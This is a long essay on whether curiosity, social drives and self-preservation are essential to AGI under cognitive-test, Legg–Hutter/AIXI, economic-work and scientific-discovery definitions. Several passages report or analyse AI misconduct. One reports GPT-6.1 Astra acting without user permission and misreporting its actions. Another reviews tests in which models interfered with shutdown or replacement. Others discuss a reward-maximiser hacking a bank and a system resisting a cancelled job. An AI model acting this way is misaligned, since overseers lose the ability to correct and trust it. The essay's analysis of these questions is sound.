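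Riveros and colleagues think that separate brain circuits serve motivation and cognition. They cite one patient who lost self-activation but kept normal executive function, and another with the reverse pattern. If they are right, the professor may have failed at card sorting because his strokes also affected a neighbouring circuit. The number of words LD could produce for a given letter did triple, so drive may help when a candidate has to keep generating answers. However, this evidence comes from only one patient.

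### What the patients had already learned

The patients show that a mind can perform well on demand with very little drive, but not that such a mind could have developed without drives. The professor had worked energetically for decades before his strokes, and his interests had ranged from gardening to fine cooking. He could answer questions afterwards because he had spent a lifetime learning.

Curiosity probably helps people become well educated. A child who reads about volcanoes for fun will know more about them than an equally bright child who doesn't, and general knowledge is a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. But even a strong link between curiosity and achievement would not show that curiosity is essential. Almost every child has some curiosity, so comparing more and less curious pupils reveals little about a learner with none. A bored pupil can also pass if a strict teacher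 keeps setting the work.

Developers choose the text that a language model is trained on, and the model learns from it without needing to be curious about it. GPT-5 reached 57% this way. Its largest gap was in long-term memory storage, where the sample questions concern things a user has already told or shown the system, such as a grocery list or the ending of a novel. The system has to retain this information but doesn't have to seek it out. But GPT-5 was well short of 100%, so nobody can be sure what training would close the remaining gaps.

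### Grades for the cognitive-test criterion

Curiosity is **not needed**, because the examiner sets the questions and, for a system trained on human writing, people have already done most of the exploring. If Byrnes is right, curiosity would be "needed in training" for a machine that had to learn about the world from nothing, as a baby does.

Social drives are also not needed, although social skill is part of the criterion. A candidate must work out what another person knows and recognise an angry face, but it doesn't have to care about them, or even pretend to, as it would in the Turing test.

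Self-preservation is not needed either, even as a means of passing the tests, because the examiner keeps the machine running for as long as the exam lasts. If the system must remember last week's conversation, a technician can preserve its memory between sessions with a backup.

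## Achieving goals in any environment: the Legg–Hutter definition

Somebody has to choose the fixed list of tasks in a cognitive test. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoided this choice by including every task that a computer could generate. They looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common, and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that observes and acts, such as a fly, a program or a person. They then expressed this definition of intelligence as an equation.

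Many agents can't understand instructions, so Legg and Hutter convey the goal through rewards, as a trainer does with a dog. After each action the environment gives the agent a reward, and the agent has to work out what earns it. They concede that a mind with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they exclude it from their definition because nobody could observe its intelligence. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, can still earn rewards because some environments reward correct answers.

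### The formula

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and produces the next action |
| $\mu$ | An environment: a rule that takes the history, including the agent's latest action, and produces the next observation and a reward between 0 and 1 |
| $E$ | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
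| $V_\mu^\pi$ | The total reward that the agent can expect, on average, in environment $\mu$ |
| $K(\mu)$ | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer |
| $2^{-K(\mu)}$ | The weight of the environment in the total |
| $\Upsilon(\pi)$ | The agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence |

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess superbly but fails at nearly everything else, so it scores very low, below even a crude learner that only records which actions have led to reward.

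The formula doesn't set a minimum score for AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with colleagues nearly twenty years later, uses "AGI" informally for a system at about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. It treats the score as a continuum that doesn't need an exact threshold. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. We can therefore test whether a drive is essential by asking whether an agent could get a very high score without it.

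The criterion includes none of the three drives. Its equation counts only the rewards an agent collects, and Legg and Hutter place no limits on how the agent works internally.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the rest. It then finds the course of action with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses, takes the first step, and repeats the process after the next observation.

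*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) puts this in two lines. The first combines the hypotheses $\nu$, with starting weights $w(\nu)$, into a single mixture $\xi$ that predicts the observations and rewards $e$ that will follow from actions $a$:

$$\xi(e \,\|\, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e \,\|\, a)$$

The second picks the best action given the history $h$:

$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h, a)$$

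Here $Q^*_\xi(h,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. AIXI explores even though neither line contains a bonus for novelty, surprise or learning.

### Two levers

For example, an agent might have to choose between two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives either 0.9 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the 0.9 case.

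With one pull, the agent should choose A, because B's average reward is only 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. With ten pulls, it can try B once and then stay with whichever lever is better.

| Plan for ten pulls | If B pays 0.9 | If B pays 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull A every time | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Try B first, then use the better lever | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

On average, trying B yields 0.14 less than A on the first pull. But B has a 0.4 chance of yielding 0.4 more than A, which adds an expected 0.16 on each of the nine remaining pulls, or 1.44 altogether. That 1.44 is the value of information, which is how much knowing something is expected to improve later choices. Even with only two pulls, trying B first is slightly better (1.02 against 1.00). Dividing every reward by ten keeps the total within Legg and Hutter's limit and leaves the comparison unchanged.

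A third lever could give no reward but light up a different random pattern each time, like the screen of static that can trap a learner rewarded for surprise. An agent that plans like AIXI has no reason to pull this lever again once it is confident that the patterns don't help it get reward. *From AGI to ASI* draws the same contrast between exploration bonuses and AIXI, which explores only where it expects the results to be useful and stops when it is sure enough.

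### Can calculation do curiosity's work?

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* is from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns against building superintelligence. The article uses the value of information to argue that a superintelligence probably wouldn't have human-like curiosity. It accepts that any capable mind has to investigate unfamiliar things, but argues that a mind can take an interest in finding things out without delighting in discovery.

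One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery before making it. Someone who digs in an odd patch of soil out of curiosity may find buried treasure. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that people's instincts about what to investigate come from evolution, which kept the instincts that had proved useful. A machine could study the same history and adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom but digging up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort. It could also revise the policy much faster than evolution can. Human curiosity isn't especially good at finding what is useful, since students who enjoy stories about Thor are often bored by the far more useful mathematics of lightning.

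On this view, such a machine doesn't need a love of discovery, just as a good chess player doesn't need a sentimental attachment to pawns to protect them when that helps to win. *If Anyone Builds It* describes pure calculation as the most likely outcome, though not a certain one, and allows that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake.

AIXI is good support for the claim that calculation *can* replace curiosity. Its planning includes the value of looking from the first step, so it doesn't have to learn that looking is useful. This counters Byrnes's argument that a system that knows nothing needs a drive to look.

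The claim that calculation is the most efficient method is weaker. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer, however fast, could carry out its procedure exactly. A real machine has limited time, and estimating the value of every possible investigation could easily take longer than investigating a few things that look surprising. A drive towards surprises might then be a sensible shortcut. The machine could learn rules of thumb instead, as *If Anyone Builds It* suggests, but it would first need experience to learn them from. Byrnes's argument may therefore still apply to machines that someone could build.

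Some experimental evidence suggests that agents may not need the shortcut. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that agents trained only to maximise reward, with no bonus for exploring, consistently sought information. This depended on conditions including recurring patterns in the environment and a memory that let the agents use them.

### When planning stops too soon

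Hutter conjectured that, in the long run, AIXI would do as well on average as an agent that knew the true environment. Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it can do worse. As *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) explains, the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

The lever example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent starts with a 60% belief that touching lever B will permanently break both levers, and a 40% belief that B always gives a reward of 0.9. Over $n$ pulls, the agent expects a total reward of $0.36n$ from trying B and $0.5n$ from staying with A, so it never tries B, however large $n$ is. If B is in fact safe, the agent gets 0.5 per pull instead of 0.9, and it never discovers the mistake because pulling A gives it no information about B.

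Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a much more general version. They construct starting beliefs under which any departure from a chosen behaviour probably leads to "hell", zero reward forever. AIXI then sticks to that behaviour, however mediocre, unless it expects the behaviour to earn almost nothing. They suggest adding an exploration component, perhaps like that of knowledge-seeking agents, which aim only to learn.

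*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives another remedy, Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the levers, it would sometimes act as if B were safe, pull it and find out whether it is. This isn't curiosity either, because the agent gets no reward for finding out.

These results are about whether an agent eventually does as well as possible in every environment. Legg and Hutter's score is a weighted average across environments, and AIXI by definition has the highest possible score. Adding curiosity therefore can't raise its score if the reference computer and starting beliefs stay the same. The bolder agent gains where B is safe but, after weighting, loses at least as much where B is a trap. So planning alone may not be enough to master every environment, but the failures don't show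 that a high score requires curiosity.

The Legg–Hutter score depends on the choice of reference computer, which determines which environments count as simple. Leike and Hutter show that a perverse choice can put almost any behaviour near the top, so even an agent that never explored could score close to the maximum. Any conclusion about drives therefore assumes a reasonably natural reference computer, and there is no agreement on which one that is.

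Exploring enough to master every environment is also dangerous for the agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that an agent guaranteed to achieve such mastery has to keep trying everything. Assuming no course of action brings near-perfect reward forever, the agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or become unable to do so. They propose an agent that leaves the exploring to a mentor and calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot.

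### Death as zero reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent no longer observes or acts. AIXI can represent this because the probabilities in its hypotheses may add up to less than 1. If a hypothesis gives the next observation a 70% chance of being "warm" and a 20% chance of being "cold", with no other possibilities, the missing 10% is the chance that there will be no next observation. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a state that gives zero reward for ever.

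Whether death is bad therefore depends on how a reward of zero compares with the alternatives. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can stay in a warm room for a reward of 0.9 per step, stay in a cold room for 0.2 per step, or walk off a cliff. The table shows the total reward for each choice, first with the original rewards and then with the same amount subtracted from every reward the agent can receive while alive.

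| Choice | Original rewards | Lowered by 0.5 | Lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room | 9 | 4 | −1 |
| Cold room | 2 | −3 | −8 |
| Cliff | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cliff is the worst choice with the original rewards but the best when every reward is 1 lower. In the middle column, the agent prefers the warm room but would choose the cliff if the cold room were the only alternative. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, and here the warm room stays ahead of the cold one throughout. The cliff's rank changes because the subtraction doesn't affect the zero that comes with death. If the designer gave death an explicit reward and lowered that by 1 as well, the cliff would total −10 and be last again. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI so that a designer can assign a value directly to histories that end.

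Martin and colleagues say that the range of rewards sets the strength of the agent's "self-preservation drive". But survival isn't part of the reward in any of the three columns. When the agent avoids the cliff, survival is an instrumental goal, because a dead agent collects nothing. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

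Legg and Hutter's definition keeps reward between 0 and 1, so an agent can never get more reward by dying than by staying alive. It can get the same amount, for instance when it has already collected all the reward its environment will ever provide.

The Legg–Hutter definition doesn't require an intelligent agent to survive. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note only if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer because it was the best choice given the evidence.

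Survival can also make AIXI overconfident. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe world and to one with a 10% risk of death at every step. If it is still alive after twenty steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of about 11% and estimates the risk of death at the next step at about 1%. If the world really is dangerous, the risk is still 10%. AIXI can't learn this by dying, because a dead agent learns nothing. But it can still believe that a cliff is deadly if it has never jumped. A built-in fear of danger might not fade with survival, which is a possible advantage of a drive over a calculation. However, it would also stop the agent from relaxing in a world that really was safe.

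### Environments with other agents in them

*From AGI to ASI* points out that the set of all computable tasks includes the cooperative ones. An agent with a very high score should therefore be able to predict other agents, bargain with them and earn their help, but this doesn't settle whether it also has to care about them.

Imagine that a partner will share a prize with the agent in each of ten rounds. The agent gets 0.5 whenever it shares fairly, or it can grab 0.9, after which the partner leaves for good. Grabbing in the first round earns 0.9 in total, and sharing every time earns 5.0. Sharing nine times and grabbing in the last round earns 5.4, so a pure planner will share fairly until the tenth round and then grab. An agent with a sense of guilt might share in the tenth round too, and would then earn 0.4 less.

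Other environments contain partners who reward greed and punish generosity, and a program for such a partner needn't be much longer than one for a partner who rewards generosity. Kindness therefore has no obvious general advantage across all computable environments. The agent needs the social skill to work out what sort of partner it has.

Dealing with people also contributes very little to the score. An environment with people is presumably far more complex than one with two levers. If describing it takes even 1,000 extra bits, its weight is smaller by a factor of about $10^{301}$, so an agent could be hopeless with people and lose almost none of its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor to weight them. *From AGI to ASI* mentions that the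 tasks could be restricted to those of present or future human interest. This would make social skill matter much more, but a planner could still cooperate for the sake of reward.

AIXI also can't represent other agents like itself, because it considers only computable environments, and an environment containing another AIXI isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that can reason about one another, but this gives them no reason to care about each other.

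### How the drives grade

Curiosity is needed only as a means. An agent has to explore to score well in unfamiliar environments, but AIXI explores to gain later reward. For a machine with limited computing power, curiosity's grade could instead be "needed in training" if no planning method it can run explores enough at the start.

This definition does not require social drives. Considerate behaviour earns reward in some environments and loses it in others, so an agent does best by learning which kind it is in.

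An agent needs self-preservation only as a means to reward, in environments where it could die while there is still reward to collect. This conclusion depends on a seemingly minor detail of the definition, that rewards range from 0 to 1. If they ranged from −1 to 0, an agent that avoided death would often score worse than one that sought it.

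## Doing most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition tests systems on work that employers pay for, whereas Legg and Hutter let a reward stand for any goal.

Business Standard splits this definition into two demands: a system has to be capable across different kinds of work, and it has to do the work without a person directing every action. The word "most" loosens the first demand. A system could meet the charter's definition even if it were very bad at nursing, whereas it passes Hendrycks and colleagues' test only with full marks. Under the charter, a drive is essential only if the jobs that need it make up too much of the economy for a system without it to do "most" of the work. The charter doesn't specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages.

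The second demand, that the system be "highly autonomous", is vague about how much the system must decide for itself. A manager whose company tells her to run its Leeds branch and then leaves her alone for a year has a good deal of autonomy, but somebody else decided that Leeds should have a branch. If the system only has to be as autonomous as this manager, it can take its goal from an employer. If it must also decide which branches to open and why, it needs some source of goals, though that source needn't be a human drive.

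OpenAI has also used a definition with neither requirement. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". An oracle that only answers questions might meet this definition.

### The claim about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate browsers, spreadsheets and other desktop software. Greg Brockman, the company's president, was referring to AGI when he told reporters that "for me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he once predicted AGI would arrive in one big moment, but now thinks it has come in bits and pieces. OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials.

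Those materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, which TechRepublic considers an odd omission. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra placed significantly lower than its predecessor when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its version of GDPval. Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle test in one set-up and 62.7% in another, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, also declined to call the model AGI.

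The evidence on autonomy is mixed too. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step business processes. The research firm Forrester classifies Astra as an early form of AGI, but Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* notes that this classification assumes close supervision. It is hard to call a closely supervised system "highly autonomous".

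Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) offers a plausible explanation of the disagreement. Some people use "AGI" for a system that does well-defined tasks under human supervision, while others reserve it for one that an employer could leave to work alone, as it would a trusted employee. Brockman was probably using the first meaning, while the charter's wording is closer to the second. A system can also be able to work alone without being reliable enough to be left unsupervised. At the end of September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at the company, said that in tests it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done.

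The definition of AGI once had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a clause in their contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. A 2023 agreement reportedly set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. Under terms Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI would share its revenue until an expert panel verified AGI.

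Under the current terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the clause has been dropped, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Brockman now describes AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's 2026 *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

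The profit threshold would have led to very different conclusions about which drives are essential. It required neither breadth nor autonomy, so a company could in principle have reached it by selling the answers of an oracle that had no curiosity, sympathy or will to survive.

### What tests of paid work leave to the system

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the charter's first requirement. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. Graders compare the model's work with a human expert's.

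The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects worth $144,000, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder. Evaluators compare a system's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the system did at least as well. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for the newer model Fable 5, less than eight months after the previous leader's first published scores, which were in the low single digits. The Decoder gives 16.1% for the same model.

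| Test | What the system receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A prompt, background information and reference files | As good as or better than the expert in about 74% of comparisons |
| Remote Labor Index | A well-defined, self-contained freelance project | 15.8% of projects |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | A long professional task with an outcome that graders can verify | 45.9% of tasks |

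The percentages aren't comparable because the tests use different jobs, models and standards. The last row comes from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 public tasks. Astra scored 42.6% on it, a little behind the leader.

In all three tests, someone has already decided what needs doing. Each task in *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) comes with its context and files, so the system doesn't have to discover that the client has a problem. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't imply that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

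Long-running trials such as Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small shop, come closer to the charter's second requirement. A shopkeeper has to work out what customers want and when to reorder, and can't find the answers in a reference file. But the shop's owner can still set the goal of making a profit.

### Curiosity when the employer sets the goal

OpenAI expects that "a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing." If so, the company's idea of autonomy is closer to that of a branch manager, who works toward goals set by others, than to that of a founder, who sets them. A system with this kind of autonomy won't need curiosity to choose its projects, though it will still have to find things out in order to finish them.

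Suppose a bookkeeper notices that two invoices from the same supplier, dated three months apart, have consecutive numbers. A curious bookkeeper might look into this because it's odd, but one who only wants the accounts to be right would look into it too, because a supplier with no other customers in three months may not be a real business. Byrnes makes the same point about the AGI inventing a solar cell.

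A bookkeeper's curiosity can be useful to her employer. She might read about a supplier's trade for fun and, a year later, recognise that the company is paying too much for packaging. A system that investigates only what seems relevant to its task could miss this. But an employer who values such discoveries can tell the system to look for savings or to spend a tenth of its time exploring, and the system would then explore because the employer wanted it to.

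Some jobs, such as research, mainly involve discovering things, and their goals are harder to specify in advance. But a system could be mediocre at research and still outperform people at *most* economically valuable work.

A system is more likely to need a drive such as curiosity during training. If the only reward comes when a year's accounts balance, an untrained system may never earn one and so never learn. Byrnes cites the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as a case where curiosity helped learning programs, and he assumes that AGI will need it early on for similar reasons. Bookkeeping differs from the game because firms have already produced enormous numbers of finished accounts. A system can learn from those records, or from rewards for smaller steps, before handling a whole year.

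### Byrnes's argument from sociopaths

Byrnes has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well. They understood the world, mathematics and technology, and could make and carry out elaborate plans. He argues that we would call an AI an AGI without hesitating if it could do everything such a person can do, so the usual human social drives can't be essential.

This argument suits the economic criterion particularly well, since that criterion judges people by what they can get done. But it is an incomplete test of removing social drives. Byrnes thinks that high-functioning sociopaths do have some social instincts, because they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. His other cases include autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence,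 though their social drives differ greatly. This is good evidence that no one standard set of social drives is necessary, but weaker evidence that a mind could do without all of them, especially while growing up.

One sociopath in an office can rely on colleagues who keep promises and report mistakes, but a system without sympathy that did most of the economy's work would have few such colleagues. On the other hand, a sociopath is a bad employee partly because he wants things for himself, such as money and status. A machine could lack sympathy without having those wants.

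Care work is a hard case for Byrnes. When a man with dementia refuses to wash, his carer has to notice that he is frightened and calm him, which takes social skill. She also has to keep turning a bedridden patient through the night to prevent sores, even when nobody is checking. She may do this out of sympathy or guilt, but a machine would do it if turning the patient were part of its goal.

Nobody can list everything a good carer does. A patient may be clean and fed but still lonely, and a sympathetic carer will sit down for a chat. An employer could give the machine a broader goal, the patient's wellbeing, which would give it a reason to chat. If the designers built that goal into its reward, it would be a social drive in the engineer's sense. But a machine could also pursue the patient's wellbeing only because its employer asked it to, so the job doesn't require a built-in social drive.

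Sales depends less on sympathy. A salesperson has to sense why a buyer is hesitating, and one who badly wants the buyer's approval may offer a discount too soon. Dishonesty can win a single sale, but a seller who wants repeat business has a reason to be honest even without a conscience. That reason disappears when the customer is about to move abroad, just as the pure planner in the sharing game grabbed the prize in the last round. An employer would need another safeguard for those cases, such as checking sales records.

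Much of a manager's influence on staff probably comes from appearing to care about them. People may put in more effort for a boss who remembers that their father is ill. The manager needs to remember and ask about him without sounding prompted by a calendar reminder. The effect may vanish if staff come to believe that the concern is false, so a machine manager would have to keep up the display for years.

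### A drive to raise a bank balance

One of Byrnes's examples of a non-human drive, a drive to increase a company's bank balance, is well suited to an employer's purposes. A simple version of the reward is

$$r_t = B_t - B_{t-1}$$

where $B_t$ is the balance at the end of day $t$. A system that runs a shop and adds $200 to the account each day gets a reward of 200 each day. To earn more, it has to serve customers well, control its costs and find better products. It could become very good at all of this without caring about anybody.

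Suppose the system then learns to apply for loans. Borrowing $50,000 raises the balance by $50,000 at once, which earns as much reward as 250 days of trading, because the formula doesn't count the debt. The designer could subtract debts from the balance, but the system could still break into the bank's website and change the number. Byrnes expects a drive like this to work well for a while and then fail catastrophically once the system is competent enough to find such strategies.

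The example is good evidence that a system can do a lot of valuable work with a thoroughly inhuman motive. It is less clear whether such a system would meet the charter's definition. An accountant who does excellent work for eleven months and then robs the bank hasn't outperformed her colleagues. Byrnes thinks that social instincts underlie the human desire to behave ethically, so giving a machine those instincts might prevent similar misconduct.

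Guilt is only one way to make a worker trustworthy. Banks use locks, audits and limits on who can move money, partly because they can't count on employees to feel guilt. Byrnes also mentions a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, but warns that nobody knows how to build it. Designers don't know how to build human guilt either. Employers need a trustworthy system, but the criterion doesn't require its trustworthiness to come from a social drive.

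### Work that people want from a person

Some customers want a person to do the work. The economist Pascual Restrepo considers this problem in a model of an economy with AGI. For each kind of work, Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, writes the amount done as

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the computing power devoted to the work, and $\alpha$ is the amount of computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. If $\alpha$ is 5, then 100 units of computing power do as much work as 20 units of human labour. If no amount of computing power could replace human labour, $\alpha$ would be infinite.

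Restrepo defines AGI as the technology that makes $\alpha$, the computing power needed to replicate human work, finite for every kind of work, including therapy and care. He considers the objection that a therapist's empathy may be impossible to replicate, and answers that enough computing power can make up for any deficit. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI could match the best in the world, knew you perfectly, never got tired and was always available. On this view, the human touch makes $\alpha$ high but not infinite. Care, hospitality and therapy might remain human jobs because the computing power would be more useful elsewhere.

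His answer is persuasive for medicine, where the parents of a sick child mainly want the child to recover. It's less persuasive for a live violin recital, where the audience pays partly to see a person play. Neither more computing power nor social drives can turn a machine into a person, so this kind of work counts against every machine equally, whatever its drives.

A paid companion may be an exception. A widow who pays for company might want someone who actually cares whether she is ill, and she would feel cheated by an imitation, so for her the drive is part of the service. The criterion would require social drives if most valuable work were like this, but it surely isn't at present.

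Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects that once a machine does a job better than people, the job becomes less valuable and people find new work. The charter's test therefore changes as machines improve. If people moved mainly into work that customers want from a human, a machine that had passed the test could later fail it without getting worse at anything.

Restrepo's model suggests the opposite. He distinguishes between work that an economy must expand to keep growing and "accessory" work, such as crafts, performance and fine dining, which can stay at a fixed level. Machines end up doing all of the first kind, alone or alongside people, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People could then keep doing accessory work while machines did most of the work by value. This result depends on Restrepo's assumptions that computing power grows without limit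 and that human-only work doesn't become an ever larger part of what people want to buy.

### Self-preservation on a long job

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that nobody needs to build a drive for self-preservation into an AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Both can be right, because Russell's robot doesn't need a built-in drive to survive. Survival is an instrumental goal for it, since it must survive to fetch the coffee. Martin and colleagues make Russell's point more formally by proving that a reward-maximising agent treats death as zero reward for ever.

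How much the robot should care depends on how long the job takes. Suppose that in every hour of work there is a 0.1% risk that something interrupts the system for good. The chance of finishing a job of $n$ hours is then

$$P(n) = 0.999^n$$

| Length of job | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.9% |
| 7 hours, like an average GDPval task | 99.3% |
| 40 hours | 96.1% |
| 2,000 hours, about a working year | 13.5% |

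Survival hardly matters for the coffee task, but it's the main problem for the year-long job. Cutting the hourly risk to 0.01% would raise a system's chance of finishing that job from 13.5% to about 82%. Some definitions of AGI include long jobs. METR's *AGI*, a survey of definitions and likely effects, adopts one that includes complex projects lasting months.

However, the calculation assumes that an interruption ends the job. If the employer restarted the system from the beginning each time, it would finish after about 6,400 hours of work on average. If the employer saved a copy every hour and restarted from the latest one, each interruption would erase at most an hour of work. The system would face about two interruptions and finish in roughly 2,002 hours. Saved copies therefore remove most of the loss, and with it most of the system's reason to protect itself. The copies must include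 work in progress, such as half-written files, as well as the model.

Copies don't help if the employer deliberately stops the job and doesn't intend to restart it. A system that cares only about finishing would then have a reason to resist, however many backups exist. But it doesn't need to resist in order to do valuable work. An employer who cancels a project no longer wants it finished, and an employee who refuses to stop working on it isn't outperforming anyone. A system therefore has to avoid accidents to meet the criterion, but defying the employer doesn't help it do so.

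*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reviews tests by three research groups in which some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them. The testers deliberately set up these conflicts, and the behaviour seems to have been a by-product of pursuing an assigned task.

### Grading the drives for paid work

Curiosity is needed only as a means. A system that works alone has to investigate problems nobody warned it about, but wanting to do the job well can be reason enough to investigate them. For very long jobs, the grade might change to "needed in training" if designers find no other way to teach systems to do them.

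Under this definition, a system only needs to appear to have social drives. Care, sales and management go better when people feel that someone is concerned about them, and these jobs probably make up too much of the economy for a system to do most economically valuable work without them. If it could, it wouldn't need to appear to have social drives either.

Self-preservation is also needed only as a means to finishing the work, and mainly on long jobs. An employer who keeps good backups can take over most of the task of keeping the system running.

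## Doing science without human direction

Some people prefer research as the test of AGI, rather than paid work in general, because a scientist has to discover things nobody could have taught her.

_What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (Bennett, 2025) defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments. According to Bennett, this requires autonomy, agency, motives, and the ability to learn cause and effect and to balance gathering knowledge against using it.

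This criterion therefore requires motives of some kind, but Bennett doesn't say that curiosity has to be one of them. He also treats a system's purpose as what it does, so a machine that kept finding better drugs would have that as its purpose, even if its designers had never rewarded it for doing so.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a different benchmark. He wants systems that invent their own hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*). He asks whether a machine that plays Go like a world champion could have invented Go. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports a more exact version, the "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 must derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would call a system that passed this test an AGI.

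*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for a test of this kind. The developers submit their system's design and training methods. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and gives the system a dataset of everything known before it and nothing later. The system can train on this dataset and consult it during the test.

Neither version requires the system to have strong interests of its own, because it could pass by answering a great question that it would never have asked. By 1911 Einstein had been trying to fit gravity into relativity for four years and had published on the subject, so the training data in Hassabis's version would include the question in Einstein's own words. In Benrimoh and colleagues' version, the committee chooses what the system should discover.

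### Three parts of the job

The discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers shows that research involves much more than answering questions. In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in samples of stomach tissue, where most doctors thought bacteria couldn't thrive, and decided they were worth investigating. His colleague Barry Marshall later tested whether they were harmful by drinking a culture of them. Marshall's stomach became inflamed, and the two men had to work out how much this proved.

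Warren chose a question, Marshall chose an experiment, and both used the results to answer the question. A machine that does science without human direction has to do all three, and the argument that it needs curiosity is different for each.

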